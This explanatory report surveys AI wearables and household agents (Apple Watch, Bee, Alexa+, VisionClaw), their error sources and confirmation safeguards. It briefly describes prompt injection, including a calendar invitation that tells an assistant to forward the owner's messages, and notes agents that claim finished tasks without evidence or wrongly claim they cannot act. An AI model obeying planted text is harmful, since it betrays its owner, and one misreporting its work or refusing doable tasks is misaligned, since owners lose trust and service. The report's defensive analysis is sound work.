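# AI agents in wearables and household devices: risks and governance

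## What makes an everyday object an AI agent, and which ones exist?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. A wearable agent senses its surroundings and takes requests through something a person wears, such as a bracelet, pin, watch or pair of glasses. A household agent does the same through objects in a home, such as speakers, appliances, locks and robots, and can usually operate some of them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and several start-ups sell devices that partly fit these descriptions, and OpenAI plans to.

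These devices vary widely in how much they do on their own. Many AI wearables only transcribe and summarize conversations. They use an AI model but are not agents in the sense above, because nothing happens until the owner reads the summary and acts on it. Other products order groceries, so their errors can lead to unwanted deliveries and charges, whereas an error in a summary can cause the owner to misremember an appointment.

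### From SenseCam to the AI Pin

People wore recording devices long before AI models could go through the recordings. Microsoft's SenseCam, which researchers were using by 2006, was a small camera that hung round the neck. It took a wide-angle photograph whenever its sensors detected a change in movement, light or temperature, and could take 2,000 pictures or more in a day. Software then divided the day into events and showed one picture for each. Researchers tried the camera mostly on people with poor memory, and patients with Alzheimer's disease or amnesia found it easier to recall a day after looking through its pictures. Cathal Gurrin of Dublin City University, who has worn one for most of his waking hours since 2006, has collected over 13 million images. That is too many for a person to look through, and AI models now do roughly this task.

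Google Glass put a camera on the wearer's face in the early 2010s. *AI's next battleground is your body*, in Scientific American, recounts that cinemas and bars banned its wearers. Amazon's Echo, a speaker with the voice assistant Alexa, went on sale in 2014 and met less resistance, perhaps because people used it at home. In April 2024 the start-up Humane began shipping its AI Pin, a badge with a camera, a microphone and a projector that displayed text on the wearer's palm. It was meant as a general assistant without a screen, and it cost $699 plus $24 a month. The YouTuber Marques Brownlee called it "the worst product I've ever reviewed", and Humane closed within a year.

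The makers of most later devices promised less. A start-up called Bee sold a $50 bracelet that took notes on conversations, and another, Limitless, sold a similar pendant. Amazon bought Bee in 2025, and Meta bought Limitless that December.

### The parts, and the terms for them

*AI at your Fingertips* (Zhao, Amores and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype ring that shows how the parts of a wearable agent work together. The wearer presses a touch pad on the ring and whispers a command, for instance to research hiking trails and email friends a poll about them. The ring's microphone records the command and sends it to the wearer's phone over Bluetooth. The phone itself turns the speech into text and sends only the text to a server. There, a large language model (GPT-4.1 in this prototype) works out the steps and carries them out using a web browser, an email account and a file store, which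 it reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common format in which models call other software. The ring then vibrates with three short clicks if the task succeeded or four long buzzes if it failed.

Commercial wearables use much the same chain of sensor, companion phone and cloud model. The Bee bracelet streams audio to the phone and from there to Amazon's servers, and an Apple Watch sends encrypted audio to an iPhone, which passes a condensed text on to Apple's servers, according to a Wall Street Journal column that Mint carried. One reason for relying on other hardware is size. The ring's battery holds only 0.3 watt-hours, too little to run a large model. A speaker that plugs into the wall doesn't need the phone. If the device has a camera, the cloud model is usually a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Amazon and Apple both describe a form of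 confidential computing, which processes data in an isolated part of a server that is meant to keep even the operator from reading it.

Many products add persistent memory, which keeps information about people and events after a session ends so the system can use it in later ones. The podcast network TWiT reported that presenter Leo Laporte's Bee had built up a list of 477 facts about him. Amazon advertises insights that Bee draws from months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health readings. Amazon promises to delete the audio as soon as the model has processed it, but the memory remains because it consists of text the model generated. In memory poisoning, someone plants false or hostile content in this memory to affect what the agent does later.

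Tool access is the agent's permission to use outside services or devices, and each single use is a tool call. PYMNTS's *Amazon's Alexa+ Adds Conversational Uber Eats and Grubhub Ordering* (2026) reports that Alexa+, the successor to the original Alexa, has taken dinner orders for Uber Eats and Grubhub in conversation since 31 March 2026. Placing such an order takes tool calls to the delivery company's systems. The user cannot always grant this permission alone, so what a device can do depends partly on whether other companies let its agent use their services. Amazon has blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its marketplace, and in March it won a court order against Comet, the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity. CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports that an appeals court overturned that order in August and that the case continues.

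A confirmation step requires the agent to get the user's approval before it acts. It is the obvious safeguard against a model that has misunderstood, and also against prompt injection, in which a model treats text, sound or images from an outsider as instructions. The attack works because the model receives the owner's request and the other material it reads as one stream, with no reliable way to tell them apart. For example, an attacker might send a calendar invitation whose description tells any assistant that reads it to forward the owner's messages. The attack is called physical prompt injection when the words appear in the physical surroundings, such as on a printed sign in view of smart glasses. Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the intended result.

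The last term, bystander, means someone the device senses who neither bought it nor agreed to its terms. IBTimes UK's *Apple Watch Sparks Privacy Fears* recounts how a reporter for the news site 404 Media sat in a coffee shop wearing an Apple Watch that summarises conversations, and it took notes on other customers' holiday plans. Those customers were bystanders, as was the reporter's partner, because the watch also picked up parts of the partner's therapy session.

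### What a phone or an older smart speaker does differently

A phone has microphones, cameras and a location sensor, and some of its apps are agents. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo argues that only the smartphone captures a user's full state in real time, including location, activity and communication, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026). He may well be right about the quantity of data it captures.

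These devices differ from phone apps in how their sensing starts. A phone app generally listens when its owner opens it and asks for something. The Apple Watch detects conversations without any further request once its owner has turned the feature on. Devices vary in how continuously they listen. Bee starts only when its button is pressed, and its owner can set it to switch off after five or fifteen minutes of silence. Still, the owner of such a device decides to turn on listening perhaps once a day, rather than with each question, and can easily forget the decision by the afternoon.

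Unlike AI agents, older connected appliances make few choices for their owners. The classic Alexa mostly handled single commands, such as playing music or checking the weather, while Alexa+ takes on requests with several steps, as Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* explains. An owner who says "turn on the lights" can see whether the command worked, but "help me find my son a birthday present" leaves the device many choices. A software update alone can bring this change to a speaker someone has owned for years, which is one reason post-market monitoring (collecting evidence on how a product behaves after it is sold) matters more here than it does for a toaster.

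Zhao and colleagues tested how the lack of a screen affects users in a laboratory study with 11 people. Each participant asked the ring to summarise meeting notes and email them to themselves, to research hiking trails and send friends a poll, and to fetch stock data, analyse it and make a slide presentation. For each task they first received only vibrations, then a replay with spoken updates, and finally saw the result on a screen. With vibrations alone, they rated their confidence that the ring had received the command at 6.5, 6.4 and 5.7 for the three tasks on a scale from 1 to 7, but their confidence that it had done the job correctly at 4.5, 3.7 and 3.7. Spoken updates raised confidence in correctness by about two points on average. One participant, thinking of an email that might go to a manager, said they "would be very worried".

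The sample was small, at eleven people, and everyone got the feedback in the same order, so some of the rise may come from hearing the task a second time. The figures also measure confidence, not whether the ring got the task right. Regardless of the sample, users cannot check an email they cannot see, and the ring's sequence of touch, speech, release and vibration has no confirmation step before it sends the message.

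Unlike a phone, which usually has one owner, a smart speaker is shared by a household. Moz Thomas, a director at Amazon, told Modern Retail that Alexa is "built for the whole household, not just one person". Requests can therefore come from children, guests or the television, and the system has to identify who is speaking before it can open the right calendar.

### Three levels

Makers use the word "agent" loosely, so it helps to sort devices by what happens after they have sensed something.

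- Level 1, recording: the device records and summarises. Siri Recap on the Apple Watch belongs here.
- Level 2, proposing: the device drafts a message or suggests an action and leaves the rest to its owner. Amazon's Bee does this for those who pay for a subscription.
- Level 3, acting: the system carries out steps by itself, including steps that spend money or reach other people. Alexa+ does this for some purchases. So do the prototype ring and VisionClaw, a research system that links smart glasses to a software agent.

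The levels apply to individual functions, so one product can have functions at more than one level. Only the acting level fully meets the definition of an AI agent.

### Recorders: Apple Watch, Plaud, Pocket

Apple introduced two listening features with the Apple Watch Series 12 ($399) and Ultra 4 in September 2026. One, Live Rewind, shows a transcript of the last 15 seconds of speech when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown. The watch chimes when this happens, even in silent mode, and the wearer can save or delete the snippet.

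Siri Recap runs silently in the background. The watch detects a conversation, and some minutes later an outline of it appears in the Siri app on the phone. The outlines in the Mint column included "Currently holding 40 bucks cash" and "Tape on the ground in the office". The columnist, Nicole Nguyen, found them generally accurate but of little use to anyone but her. Summaries disappear after a week unless the owner saves them, and the owner can shorten this to one or three days, according to IBTimes UK. The feature is off by default, and the owner can limit it to certain hours or places. It is currently in beta and works only in English. Apple has given no release date for the European Union, according to TecnoAndroid's *Siri Recap su Apple Watch*.

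Reports differ on whether Siri Recap makes a transcript. John Ternus, Apple's chief executive, denied that it produces a recording or a transcript in an interview for Tom's Guide's *People are freaking out about the new 'always-listening' Apple Watches*. But the Mint column says the iPhone transcribes the audio and sends a condensed version to Apple's servers. TecnoAndroid adds that the phone does this in a sealed-off part of its chip, and that the condensed text is less than half as long as the transcript. These accounts are consistent if Ternus meant a transcript that somebody could open, since the phone does make a text of what people said but neither the owner nor Apple can read it.

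Neither feature books or sends anything, so with these functions the Apple Watch is a recorder rather than an agent.

The same goes for the small recorders that clip to a shirt or stick to the back of a phone. Plaud, the best-known maker, sells two, starting at $159, with 300 minutes of free transcription a month (Siddiqui, 2026, *Forget basic transcriptions*). According to company figures reported in Entrepreneur's *Here's What Amazon's Groundbreaking New AI Devices Can Do*, Plaud had more than 2.5 million users by September 2026, and its rival Pocket had sold more than 200,000 of its $129 devices by August. Pocket has cut free users' conversation history from 90 days to 14. In *Changes to the Free Plan*, it says that people who go back to conversations from weeks or months ago get the most out of the product, and that it needs them to subscribe. The notice describes a limit on access, which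 does not commit Pocket to deleting older conversations.

In June, Plaud's chief executive, Nathan Xu, announced a wearable planned for later in 2026 that would send what it hears directly to AI agents. It would have a battery life of eight to twelve hours and possibly its own mobile connection. He gave no price or exact release date. The device itself would still only listen, leaving any action to the agents it connects to.

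### Bee, which drafts and proposes

Amazon introduced two Bee devices in October 2026. The Frontier ($74.99) is worn on the wrist or clipped to clothing and runs for up to seven days on a charge. The Eclipse ($99.99), which Amazon says will be available "soon", is about the size of a credit card and attaches to the back of a phone with a magnet. Both take notes after the owner presses a button and show a light while they listen. Engadget's *Bee unveils two AI note-taking devices* points out that the Eclipse looks a lot like a portable battery charger, so people nearby may mistake the light for a charging indicator.

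Bee does more with its notes if the owner pays for a subscription. The purchase price covers summaries, recaps and a 14-day memory, which makes the basic Bee a recorder much like Plaud's. Bee Pro, at $11.99 a month, adds suggested to-dos, a chat assistant and the links to other services. The new devices come with 30 free days of Pro, and anyone who bought the earlier model, the Pioneer, before 15 October 2026 keeps its existing features at no charge, according to Bee. Amazon does not say whether it deletes a free user's memories after 14 days or only blocks access to them.

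With Pro, the owner can connect Gmail, Google Calendar and Microsoft Outlook. After a meeting, Bee then lists action items, drafts follow-up emails and creates calendar invitations. Nguyen's Bee reminded her to take off the car-seat cover for the next wash and told her that her family logistics were "intensifying around Thanksgiving". It also sometimes mixed up names and facts.

Amazon's wording leaves it unclear whether Bee asks the user before it sends a message. The October announcement refers to drafts, which suggests that a person sends them. In an earlier post about the same function, called Actions, Amazon went further and wrote that Bee can draft the email, create the invitation "and handle it for you". Neither text mentions a confirmation step or rules one out. On a cautious reading, Bee is a device that only proposes actions. If it does send messages without confirmation, it also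 acts, and buyers ought to know that before they connect their inbox.

In October, Amazon introduced two more opt-in links between Bee and its other services. One connects Bee to Amazon.com, so a product someone mentions at dinner, such as dish soap, can appear in the owner's recommendations. The other connects it to Alexa+, so the owner can ask a speaker for yesterday's meeting summary, which it gives after checking their voice. Amazon does not claim that Alexa+ will buy things based on what Bee overhears. But Alexa+ can take actions and now has access to Bee's notes, so a label describing either product alone would give buyers little information about what the two can do together.

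### Alexa+, which acts

Alexa+ is the clearest example of a household agent on general sale. Amazon opened it to all customers in the United States in early February 2026 and says it has tens of millions of users. It manages calendars, controls connected lights and heating, makes reservations and carries context between devices. Amazon also says customers complete three times as many purchases with it as with the old Alexa, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked that figure.

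Alexa acts most freely when shopping. According to Amazon, Alexa for Shopping tracks prices, fills the cart, reorders household goods and buys an item once it reaches the customer's target price. Thomas used it this way for an electric guitar for his son. A function called Buy for Me completes purchases at other online shops with the customer's saved payment and delivery details, according to Shrivastava in *Amazon combines Rufus, Alexa+ to bring agentic AI-led shopping experience*. In November 2026, Amazon also began letting a small group of invited customers shop by text message.

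Whether Alexa+ asks for approval before acting depends on the task. Tom's Guide's *Amazon's new text-to-shop feature arrives ahead of the holidays* reports that Alexa+ asks for approval before buying when a customer texts it to reorder something, but the customer can also tell it to add items to the cart automatically whenever they are mentioned. A customer who sets a target price approves the purchase once, in advance, and Alexa+ may buy the item weeks later, when the customer is no longer thinking about it.

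Buying at a set price is weak evidence of agency, because a simple program can follow that rule without AI. The model makes its own choices when it decides which product fits a vague request and works out how to get through a checkout page. Alexa+ meets the definition of an AI agent because it also does these things, though mostly within Amazon's shop and a list of partners.

As for memory, Amazon keeps text transcripts of requests, which users can delete at any time. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* states that even after deletion, the company may still retain other records, including attachments, information the user provided during the interaction, products they searched for and actions Alexa took.

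### Glasses, refrigerators and Google's speakers

Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, with more than two million pairs sold by early 2026, have a camera, microphones and small loudspeakers. They give directions, answer questions, translate, send messages, and read signs and menus aloud for people with poor sight. Sending a message at the wearer's spoken request is a tool call, but a short one that leaves the model little to decide. As sold, the glasses are closer to a voice assistant with a camera than to an agent, though VisionClaw shows that the same kind of hardware can support an agent.

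In October 2025, Google began replacing its older voice assistant on home speakers and displays with its Gemini model, under the name Gemini for Home. It holds a conversation, operates connected devices and can summarise what a household's cameras saw. Most of its work is therefore at the recording level or consists of simple commands, and it does less buying and booking than Alexa+. Kitchen appliances do even less on their own. Samsung has sold refrigerators with an inside camera that recognises food and keeps a list of it, which is useful but is still only recording.

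### OpenAI's speaker

OpenAI has confirmed that it is working on a device, but all further details come from press reports, and the plans have already changed. The first product is apparently a portable speaker with a camera and no screen, developed with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. It would control smart-home accessories, respond to messages, and have some mechanical parts that move by themselves to make it seem alive. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) adds that the speaker would recognize faces and handle purchases. The article also reports that staff heard in an internal presentation that the speaker would observe users and make suggestions, such as going to bed early before a morning meeting.

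MacRumors expects OpenAI's speaker in early 2027, delayed from 2026, at $200 to $300, while TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) puts the price above $300. If the reports about the speaker hold, which nobody outside the company can test yet, it would combine a camera that watches the room with the ability to buy things, which none of the bracelets and recorders above has. Kuo also expects OpenAI to begin mass production of a phone in the first half of 2027.

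The table sets out the main devices by what they sense, keep and do. A dash means that the source named gives no period.

| Device and status | Senses | Keeps, and for how long | Can do | Asks first? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Watch, Live Rewind (on sale, beta feature) | Last 15 seconds of speech, on request | The snippet, if the wearer saves it | Shows a short transcript | Takes no outside action | Mint |
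| Apple Watch, Siri Recap (on sale, beta feature) | Conversations it detects | Summaries for one, three or seven days unless the owner saves them | Summarises | Takes no outside action | IBTimes UK |
| Plaud Note and NotePin (on sale) | Speech | – | Transcribes, summarises | Takes no outside action | Siddiqui |
| Pocket, free plan (on sale) | Speech | Access to the last 14 days | Transcribes, summarises | Takes no outside action | Pocket |
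| Bee, free plan (Frontier on sale; Eclipse announced) | Speech, after a button press | 14-day memory | Summarises | Takes no outside action | Amazon |
| Bee with Pro | The same, plus email, calendar and health data if the owner connects them | – (the user can delete transcripts and summaries) | Suggests to-dos, drafts emails, creates invitations | Amazon does not say | Amazon |
| Alexa+ on Echo speakers and displays (on sale, US) | Spoken and typed requests | Transcripts until the user deletes them; some other records may remain | Controls the home, books, orders, buys | For text-message reorders, yes; for target-price purchases, only at set-up | Amazon, Tom's Guide, Modern Retail |
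| Ring (research prototype) | Speech, while the wearer presses the pad | – | Browses, emails, makes files | No confirmation step in the published sequence | Zhao and colleagues |
| OpenAI speaker (press reports, early 2027) | Sound and images of the room | – | Reportedly home control, messages, purchases | – | MacRumors, MacRumors |

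## How does a wearable agent turn what it senses into action, and where does it err unaided?

*VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connects Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to software that can browse the web, write emails, keep notes and switch lights on and off. Its published code and performance results show the whole path from sensing to acting. It is a research system, so its error rates don't carry over to products on sale. But it runs on commercial glasses and a commercial AI model, so a product built the same way would probably have similar problems.

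### One request, from the glasses to the shop

Suppose the wearer picks up a bag of coffee and asks the glasses to check its price and reviews, and add it to the Amazon cart if they look good.

The glasses send sound and video to an app on the wearer's phone. The camera delivers 24 frames a second, but the app compresses the images and forwards only about one frame a second to save bandwidth and cost. The sound and images go to Gemini Live, Google's service for spoken conversation with an AI model (here a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash). The model processes the sound directly, without first turning it into text, and uses the images to work out which object the wearer means.

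Gemini can't shop by itself in this set-up. Its instructions give it a single tool, "execute", which it must use whenever the wearer wants something sent, looked up, changed or remembered. It calls the tool with a short description of the task in ordinary words, which the phone passes to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the wearer's Mac or on a rented server. OpenClaw opens a browser, searches Amazon, reads the rating and adds the coffee to the cart. It returns the result to Gemini, which tells the wearer aloud.

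OpenClaw therefore works from Gemini's description of the coffee. If Gemini mistakes a decaffeinated blend for the regular one, OpenClaw will search for the regular one, and the later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake. The wearer has also agreed to the item before hearing the price and has let the software decide which reviews count as good.

### How well VisionClaw worked

Liu and colleagues tested VisionClaw in a laboratory study with 12 people. Each participant did four tasks under three conditions: with VisionClaw, with OpenClaw on a phone but no camera, and with glasses that could see and answer questions but not act. With the glasses alone, participants had to finish the tasks by hand on a phone, so the success rate for that condition mostly reflects how well people do the tasks themselves. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, and the times are averages.

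| Task | VisionClaw | Agent on a phone, no camera | Glasses, no agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a note of a printed receipt | 7 of 12 (102 s) | 12 of 12 (128 s) | 12 of 12 (149 s) |
| Draft an email to the first author of a printed paper | 10 of 12 (106 s) | 8 of 12 (131 s) | 12 of 12 (216 s) |
| Look up a book's rating and add it to the cart if above 4.5 | 12 of 12 (93 s) | 11 of 12 (101 s) | 11 of 12 (89 s) |
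| Control a smart light bulb | 12 of 12 (41 s) | 12 of 12 (32 s) | 12 of 12 (86 s) |
| All tasks | 85.4% | 89.6% | 97.9% |

The differences in overall success were not statistically significant, though a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. VisionClaw did worst on receipts, with a 58% success rate, mainly because it misread small print. The phone agent didn't have this problem because participants told it what the receipt said.

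Across the four tasks combined, VisionClaw was 13% faster than the phone agent and 37% faster than the glasses alone. Participants rated the tasks 7% less difficult than with the phone agent and 46% less difficult than with the glasses alone. The evidence is stronger for the advantage over the glasses alone, which left participants to do things by hand. VisionClaw was not significantly faster than the phone agent on any single task, and the phone agent was quicker with the light bulb.

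None of the tasks included a step that was hard to undo. Participants drafted the email without sending it and filled the cart without paying, so the study doesn't show what harm the errors would have caused.

Four members of the research team then wore VisionClaw in their daily lives during February and March 2026, on 5 to 19 days each. They made 555 requests over 25.8 hours of use. Each request led to an average of 3.2 tool executions. 29% of requests led to four or more, and the longest chain had 27. The median delay before a response was 12.2 seconds.

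The wearers sorted email while brushing their teeth or walking to campus, and saved research posters to their notes by looking at them. One pointed the glasses at a crowd near a pier in San Francisco, asked what the line was for, and learned it was for a ferry. The delay bothered them less than it would have on a phone, because they could carry on with what they were doing.

These four people had inside knowledge of the system and were presumably more patient with it than a customer would be. Liu and colleagues also give no success rate for those weeks. They report that only 2% of requests got no response, but a response can still be wrong. One wearer compared giving the system a command to a "lottery".

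### Misread objects

A camera on someone's face captures whatever the person is looking at, without being deliberately aimed or held still, so the subject may be dark, blurred, half hidden or too far away. *WearVQA* tests AI models on 2,500 such images with questions and answers, because earlier tests mostly used good pictures.

*Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) reports similar errors in another smart-glasses agent. The agent mislocated objects in cluttered scenes, chose the wrong tool or misunderstood what a word like "that" referred to, left out details that a tool needed, and lost track of relevant past events. It most often misread the scene or misunderstood the request, especially in poor light or when the wearer's head moved quickly.

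Household cameras make the same sort of mistake, and far more people own them. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, in the Hindustan Times, describes a woman in Houston who got an alert at work that her neighbour's house was burning. Her camera had mistaken the brake lights of the neighbour's car for flames. A man on Long Island got a bear warning when the animal was a fat raccoon. Wyze, which made the Houston camera and claims more than 13 million users, says its descriptions are usually accurate and improving. That may be true, since these anecdotes don't show how often the errors occur.

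Some errors look avoidable. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* reports one Australian Google Home user's complaint that his cameras kept labelling cats as raccoons, which don't live in the wild in Australia, even though he had set his location. He said the cameras also sometimes labelled wallabies as people.

A false alert frightens the owner, who then has to check the video. Such errors could do more harm now that Google lets the same descriptions start actions. According to Engadget's *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*, an owner can describe an event in plain language, choose which cameras should look for it, and have it set off a routine in the home. If the system mistakes a wallaby for a person, a routine that turns on the porch light for visitors would be harmless, but one that opens a garage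 door would not.

### Speech meant for someone else

A device that listens to a room must work out who is speaking and whether the words are meant for it. *WearVox* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI models do this. The team, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, used AI glasses to make 3,842 recordings in offices, cafés, cars, streets and parks. Two or three people acted out each loosely scripted scene. In one of the five tests, a model had to issue a tool call if the wearer made a request and stay silent if the speech was only conversation.

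The team built one model that used a single channel of audio and another that used several microphones, which help it locate a voice. The first was right 85.6% of the time and the second 93.9%. If the second model's error rate held in daily life, a device that picked up 300 remarks in a day would misjudge about 18 of them. Many products reduce the problem by waiting for a wake word or a button press.

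Most of the real-time models that Lin and colleagues tried scored between 29% and 59% overall on the five tests, and they did much worse on noisy outdoor recordings. The scores reflect knowledge as well as hearing, because two of the tests asked factual questions, which a model can get wrong even if it has heard every word. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer ones probably do better.

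Sounds from outside the picture also cause errors. In an example from *EgoSound* (2026), a test that uses first-person video, the models misidentified the source of a chime that came from a shop's off-camera loudspeaker.

Owners of the early Bee bracelet could see this problem. Its founders told Android Authority in January 2025 that the owner trained the software on their own voice, so that it "only cares about what you say". Victoria Song of The Verge then wore one for a month. Al-Sibai recounts in *New AI Gadget Records Your Entire Life and Then Lies to You* that Bee treated television dialogue and a Kendrick Lamar song as part of Song's life. After a bus ride, the app suggested that Song, a New York journalist with no patients, follow up with a patient in Louisiana who might harm someone.

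Tom's Guide's *Amazon buys wearable AI startup Bee* also mentions the confusion with background media, but it relies on the same review, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence. Both describe the device before Amazon bought the company. Bee's chief executive said at the time that she was working on a way to recognise broadcasts. Amazon doesn't store the audio, which protects privacy but means that owners of a current Bee still can't replay a conversation to check a doubtful transcript.

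Google's own lists of fixes show that household speakers have the same difficulty. *Google's latest Gemini for Home update brings big improvements to voice assistant* (McNeal, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company reduced accidental activations of Gemini for Home and improved its filtering of background speech. Four months later, Google was fixing a related fault, in which Gemini kept saying it had misunderstood commands that nobody had given (Schenck, 2026, *Google is cleaning up Home's messiest bugs*). These lists are good evidence that the faults existed, but not that the fixes eliminated them.

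Another person can also change a request the owner has already begun. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants used around several people, found that systems could mistake a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for the main user. If one person is dictating a shopping list and another says "not that one, the big one" about something else, the assistant may change the list.

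Even when a device identifies the speaker correctly, it may act before the person has finished. Someone might say "book a table for four" and add "no, five" a moment later. Newer voice systems begin interpreting a sentence before it ends, which makes them faster but gives them more chances to act too early. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or an executable request. The paper argues that a pause shows only that the person may have stopped speaking, not that the system has enough evidence to act, and that treating the two alike leads to premature actions.

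### Moods inferred from remarks

A device can hear everything correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, though its inferences can also be useful. *AI devices that see, listen and record* describes Eadicicco's test of a Bee for CNN. During a board game night with friends, she mentioned that she was moving to a new apartment in the fall. The Bee app later reminded her to book movers for October, which she found useful.

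The app also told her that the move seemed to be causing her anxiety about "stability" and her "sense of home", and suggested that she photograph a favourite corner of her current apartment to take with her. Eadicicco writes that she wasn't anxious and hadn't meant to give anyone that impression. Amazon replied that Bee's insights can be less precise early on, when it has little information, and that users can mark them as inaccurate.

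Bee drew both the reminder and the diagnosis from the same remark. The need to book movers follows fairly directly from a move, but a mood depends on tone and on things that a person at a game night may never say. A wrong guess about mood is also harder to correct, because an owner can check a date against a calendar but has no record of how she felt, and some owners may believe the app. This error had no consequences because Bee only made a suggestion. An agent with permission to act on such inferences might cancel an appointment or message a relative without being asked.

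### Tasks that fail without a sign

An agent may report that it has finished a task when it has evidence only that it tried. Xu and colleagues distinguish between choosing a tool, using it, changing something as a result, and making the change the user wanted. For example, an agent might press the "add to cart" button on a page that has stopped responding, or add the right book in the wrong language.

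This kind of failure is obvious with a light bulb, because the user can see whether it is on, but not with emails, calendar entries or orders. During daily use of VisionClaw, wearers often couldn't tell whether a task was still running or had failed silently, for instance because the connection had dropped. The median wait was 12 seconds, so silence was normal at first, and wearers had no clear point at which to suspect a failure.

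The laboratory study hints that users judge success poorly, so their confidence is weak evidence that a task was completed. Participants rated their confidence that VisionClaw had done the task correctly at an average of 5.08 out of 7. They gave the same average rating to the glasses without an agent, although 97.9% of tasks succeeded with those glasses and only 85.4% with VisionClaw. With only 12 participants, the identical scores could be due to chance.

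Agents also make the opposite mistake of claiming they can't do things that they can. Engadget reports that Google has worked on making Gemini for Home less likely to do this. The mistake is irritating, but at least the user knows to try again. As late as November 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) described turning off lights and setting timers as recurring problems for Google's customers, especially as Gemini replaces the older assistant. A household agent can thus be worse than its predecessor at simple requests even when it is better at complicated ones.

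### How small errors add up

A request with many steps gives an agent many chances to fail. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is $0.98^n$. That is 92% for 4 steps and 58% for 27 steps, the length of VisionClaw's longest chain (the match with the receipt result is a coincidence). To complete 27 steps nine times out of ten, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.6% per step.

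The 98% figure is assumed for illustration, and real steps vary in reliability. VisionClaw switched a light bulb every time but often misread receipts, and a single weak step limits how reliable the whole chain can be.

Real agents may do better than the formula predicts because they can retry. If an agent detected every failure and tried once more, with the same 98% chance of success, the failure rate per step would drop from 2% to 0.04%, and the 27-step task would succeed 99% of the time. If it detected only half of its failures, the task would succeed 76% of the time. Some failures are easy to detect, such as a web page that doesn't load, but a misread total is harder to catch because it looks like any other number. Some of the 27 tool executions may also have been retries, in which case fewer than 27 steps had to go right.

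An agent that retries an order buys the item twice if the first attempt went through but the shop's reply got lost. VisionClaw, though, once warned a wearer about a duplicate in the cart.

Agents may also do worse than the retry figures, because their errors are correlated. An agent that reads the same blurred image twice will probably make the same mistake twice, and if the same model checks the result, it may well miss the mistake. If every retry repeated the original error, the 27-step figure would fall back to 58%.

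Correlation between errors at different steps doesn't by itself make a flawless run less likely, but it does make the failures larger. If the same 2% of requests went wrong at every step, the other 98% would succeed from start to finish. But a price that the agent misreads at the start can end up in a note, an email and a budget, and the error will look correct because all three agree.

### What a spoken confirmation can catch

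*Egocentric Co-Pilot* recommends a confirmation step for ambiguous situations, and this works against large, audible mistakes. If a smart speaker mistakes a line from a film for an order and asks "Shall I order two pizzas?", anyone in the room can say no. If it has heard "Tuesday" as "Thursday", reading the day back lets the user correct it.

*Jarvis* (2026), which describes an agent that joins group conversations, reports that speech recognition can get names and numbers wrong when several people are speaking. A confirmation has to get these details right, but reading them aloud doesn't always expose an error. For example, "Send it to Jon" sounds the same whether the agent has picked Jon or John from the contact list.

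The user's answer passes through the same microphone as the request, so the agent can mishear it too. A correction such as "no, fifteen" may be heard as "no, fifty". The "yes" might also come from a child, or from the television that caused the original problem. The user can also mishear the question. According to the scoring instructions of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents with simulated users, this is the most likely cause when a user reacts oddly to something the agent said correctly. Under the same instructions, an agent fails if it acts on something it misheard, and it should ask if it is unsure.

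An agent that asks for confirmation only when its confidence is low will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The camera in Houston, for example, didn't ask whether what it saw might be flames. But if an agent asks every time, people who hear the same question twenty times a day are likely to start saying yes without listening to all of it.

Speech is also slow. A 150-word email takes about a minute to read aloud, and few people will listen to that while crossing a road. The agent will more likely offer a summary, such as "I've written to your manager about Friday. Shall I send it?" The user then approves the email without knowing what it says, relying on a summary from the same software that may have made a mistake in the email. If an instruction planted by an outsider changed the email, the user could miss that too.

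Purchases raise the same problem. Amazon gives the example of a cook who runs low on flour and asks Alexa to reorder the usual brand. If Alexa only says "done", the cook doesn't learn the size of the bag, the price or the seller. Amazon's Echo Show, a speaker with a screen, can display the product page, but the cook has to look at it.

When the agent misreads an object, a confirmation step helps only if the user compares the answer with the object. A user who scans a receipt, for example, could listen to each item and check it against the paper. That would catch most errors but use up much of the time the glasses were supposed to save.

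A question asked beforehand cannot catch a failure that happens afterwards, so the agent has to check the result against what the user wanted, repair or undo any mismatch, and report what happened. Xu and colleagues call this sequence "agency closure". In the flour example, the agent would open the order after placing it and read out the size and price while there was still time to cancel.

The people who used VisionClaw every day settled on a simpler rule, leaving minor tasks to the glasses but checking purchases and emails to important contacts on a screen. Liu and colleagues suggest showing the agent's work on the wearer's phone as it happens, and later on displays built into the glasses. They concede that relying on the phone brings back the screen the glasses were meant to replace.

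*From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, proposes that an agent's authority should depend on how easily someone can reverse an action and on what it causes outside the device. By that standard, an agent can switch a light on or off without asking, because the user will notice a mistake and can quickly undo it. A payment or an email to an employer is harder to reverse and has consequences outside the device. If the device has no screen, the agent can leave the purchase in the cart or the email as a draft until the user has checked it on a phone.

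## How can an outsider steer the device through what it sees, hears or reads?

The misread receipts and misheard remarks described so far were accidents, but an attacker can cause similar failures on purpose without breaking into anything. The attacker only has to put words where the device will pick them up, for example in the title of a calendar invitation, on a sheet of paper beside a staircase, or in a sound that plays while the owner is speaking.

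### Why a model obeys the wrong text

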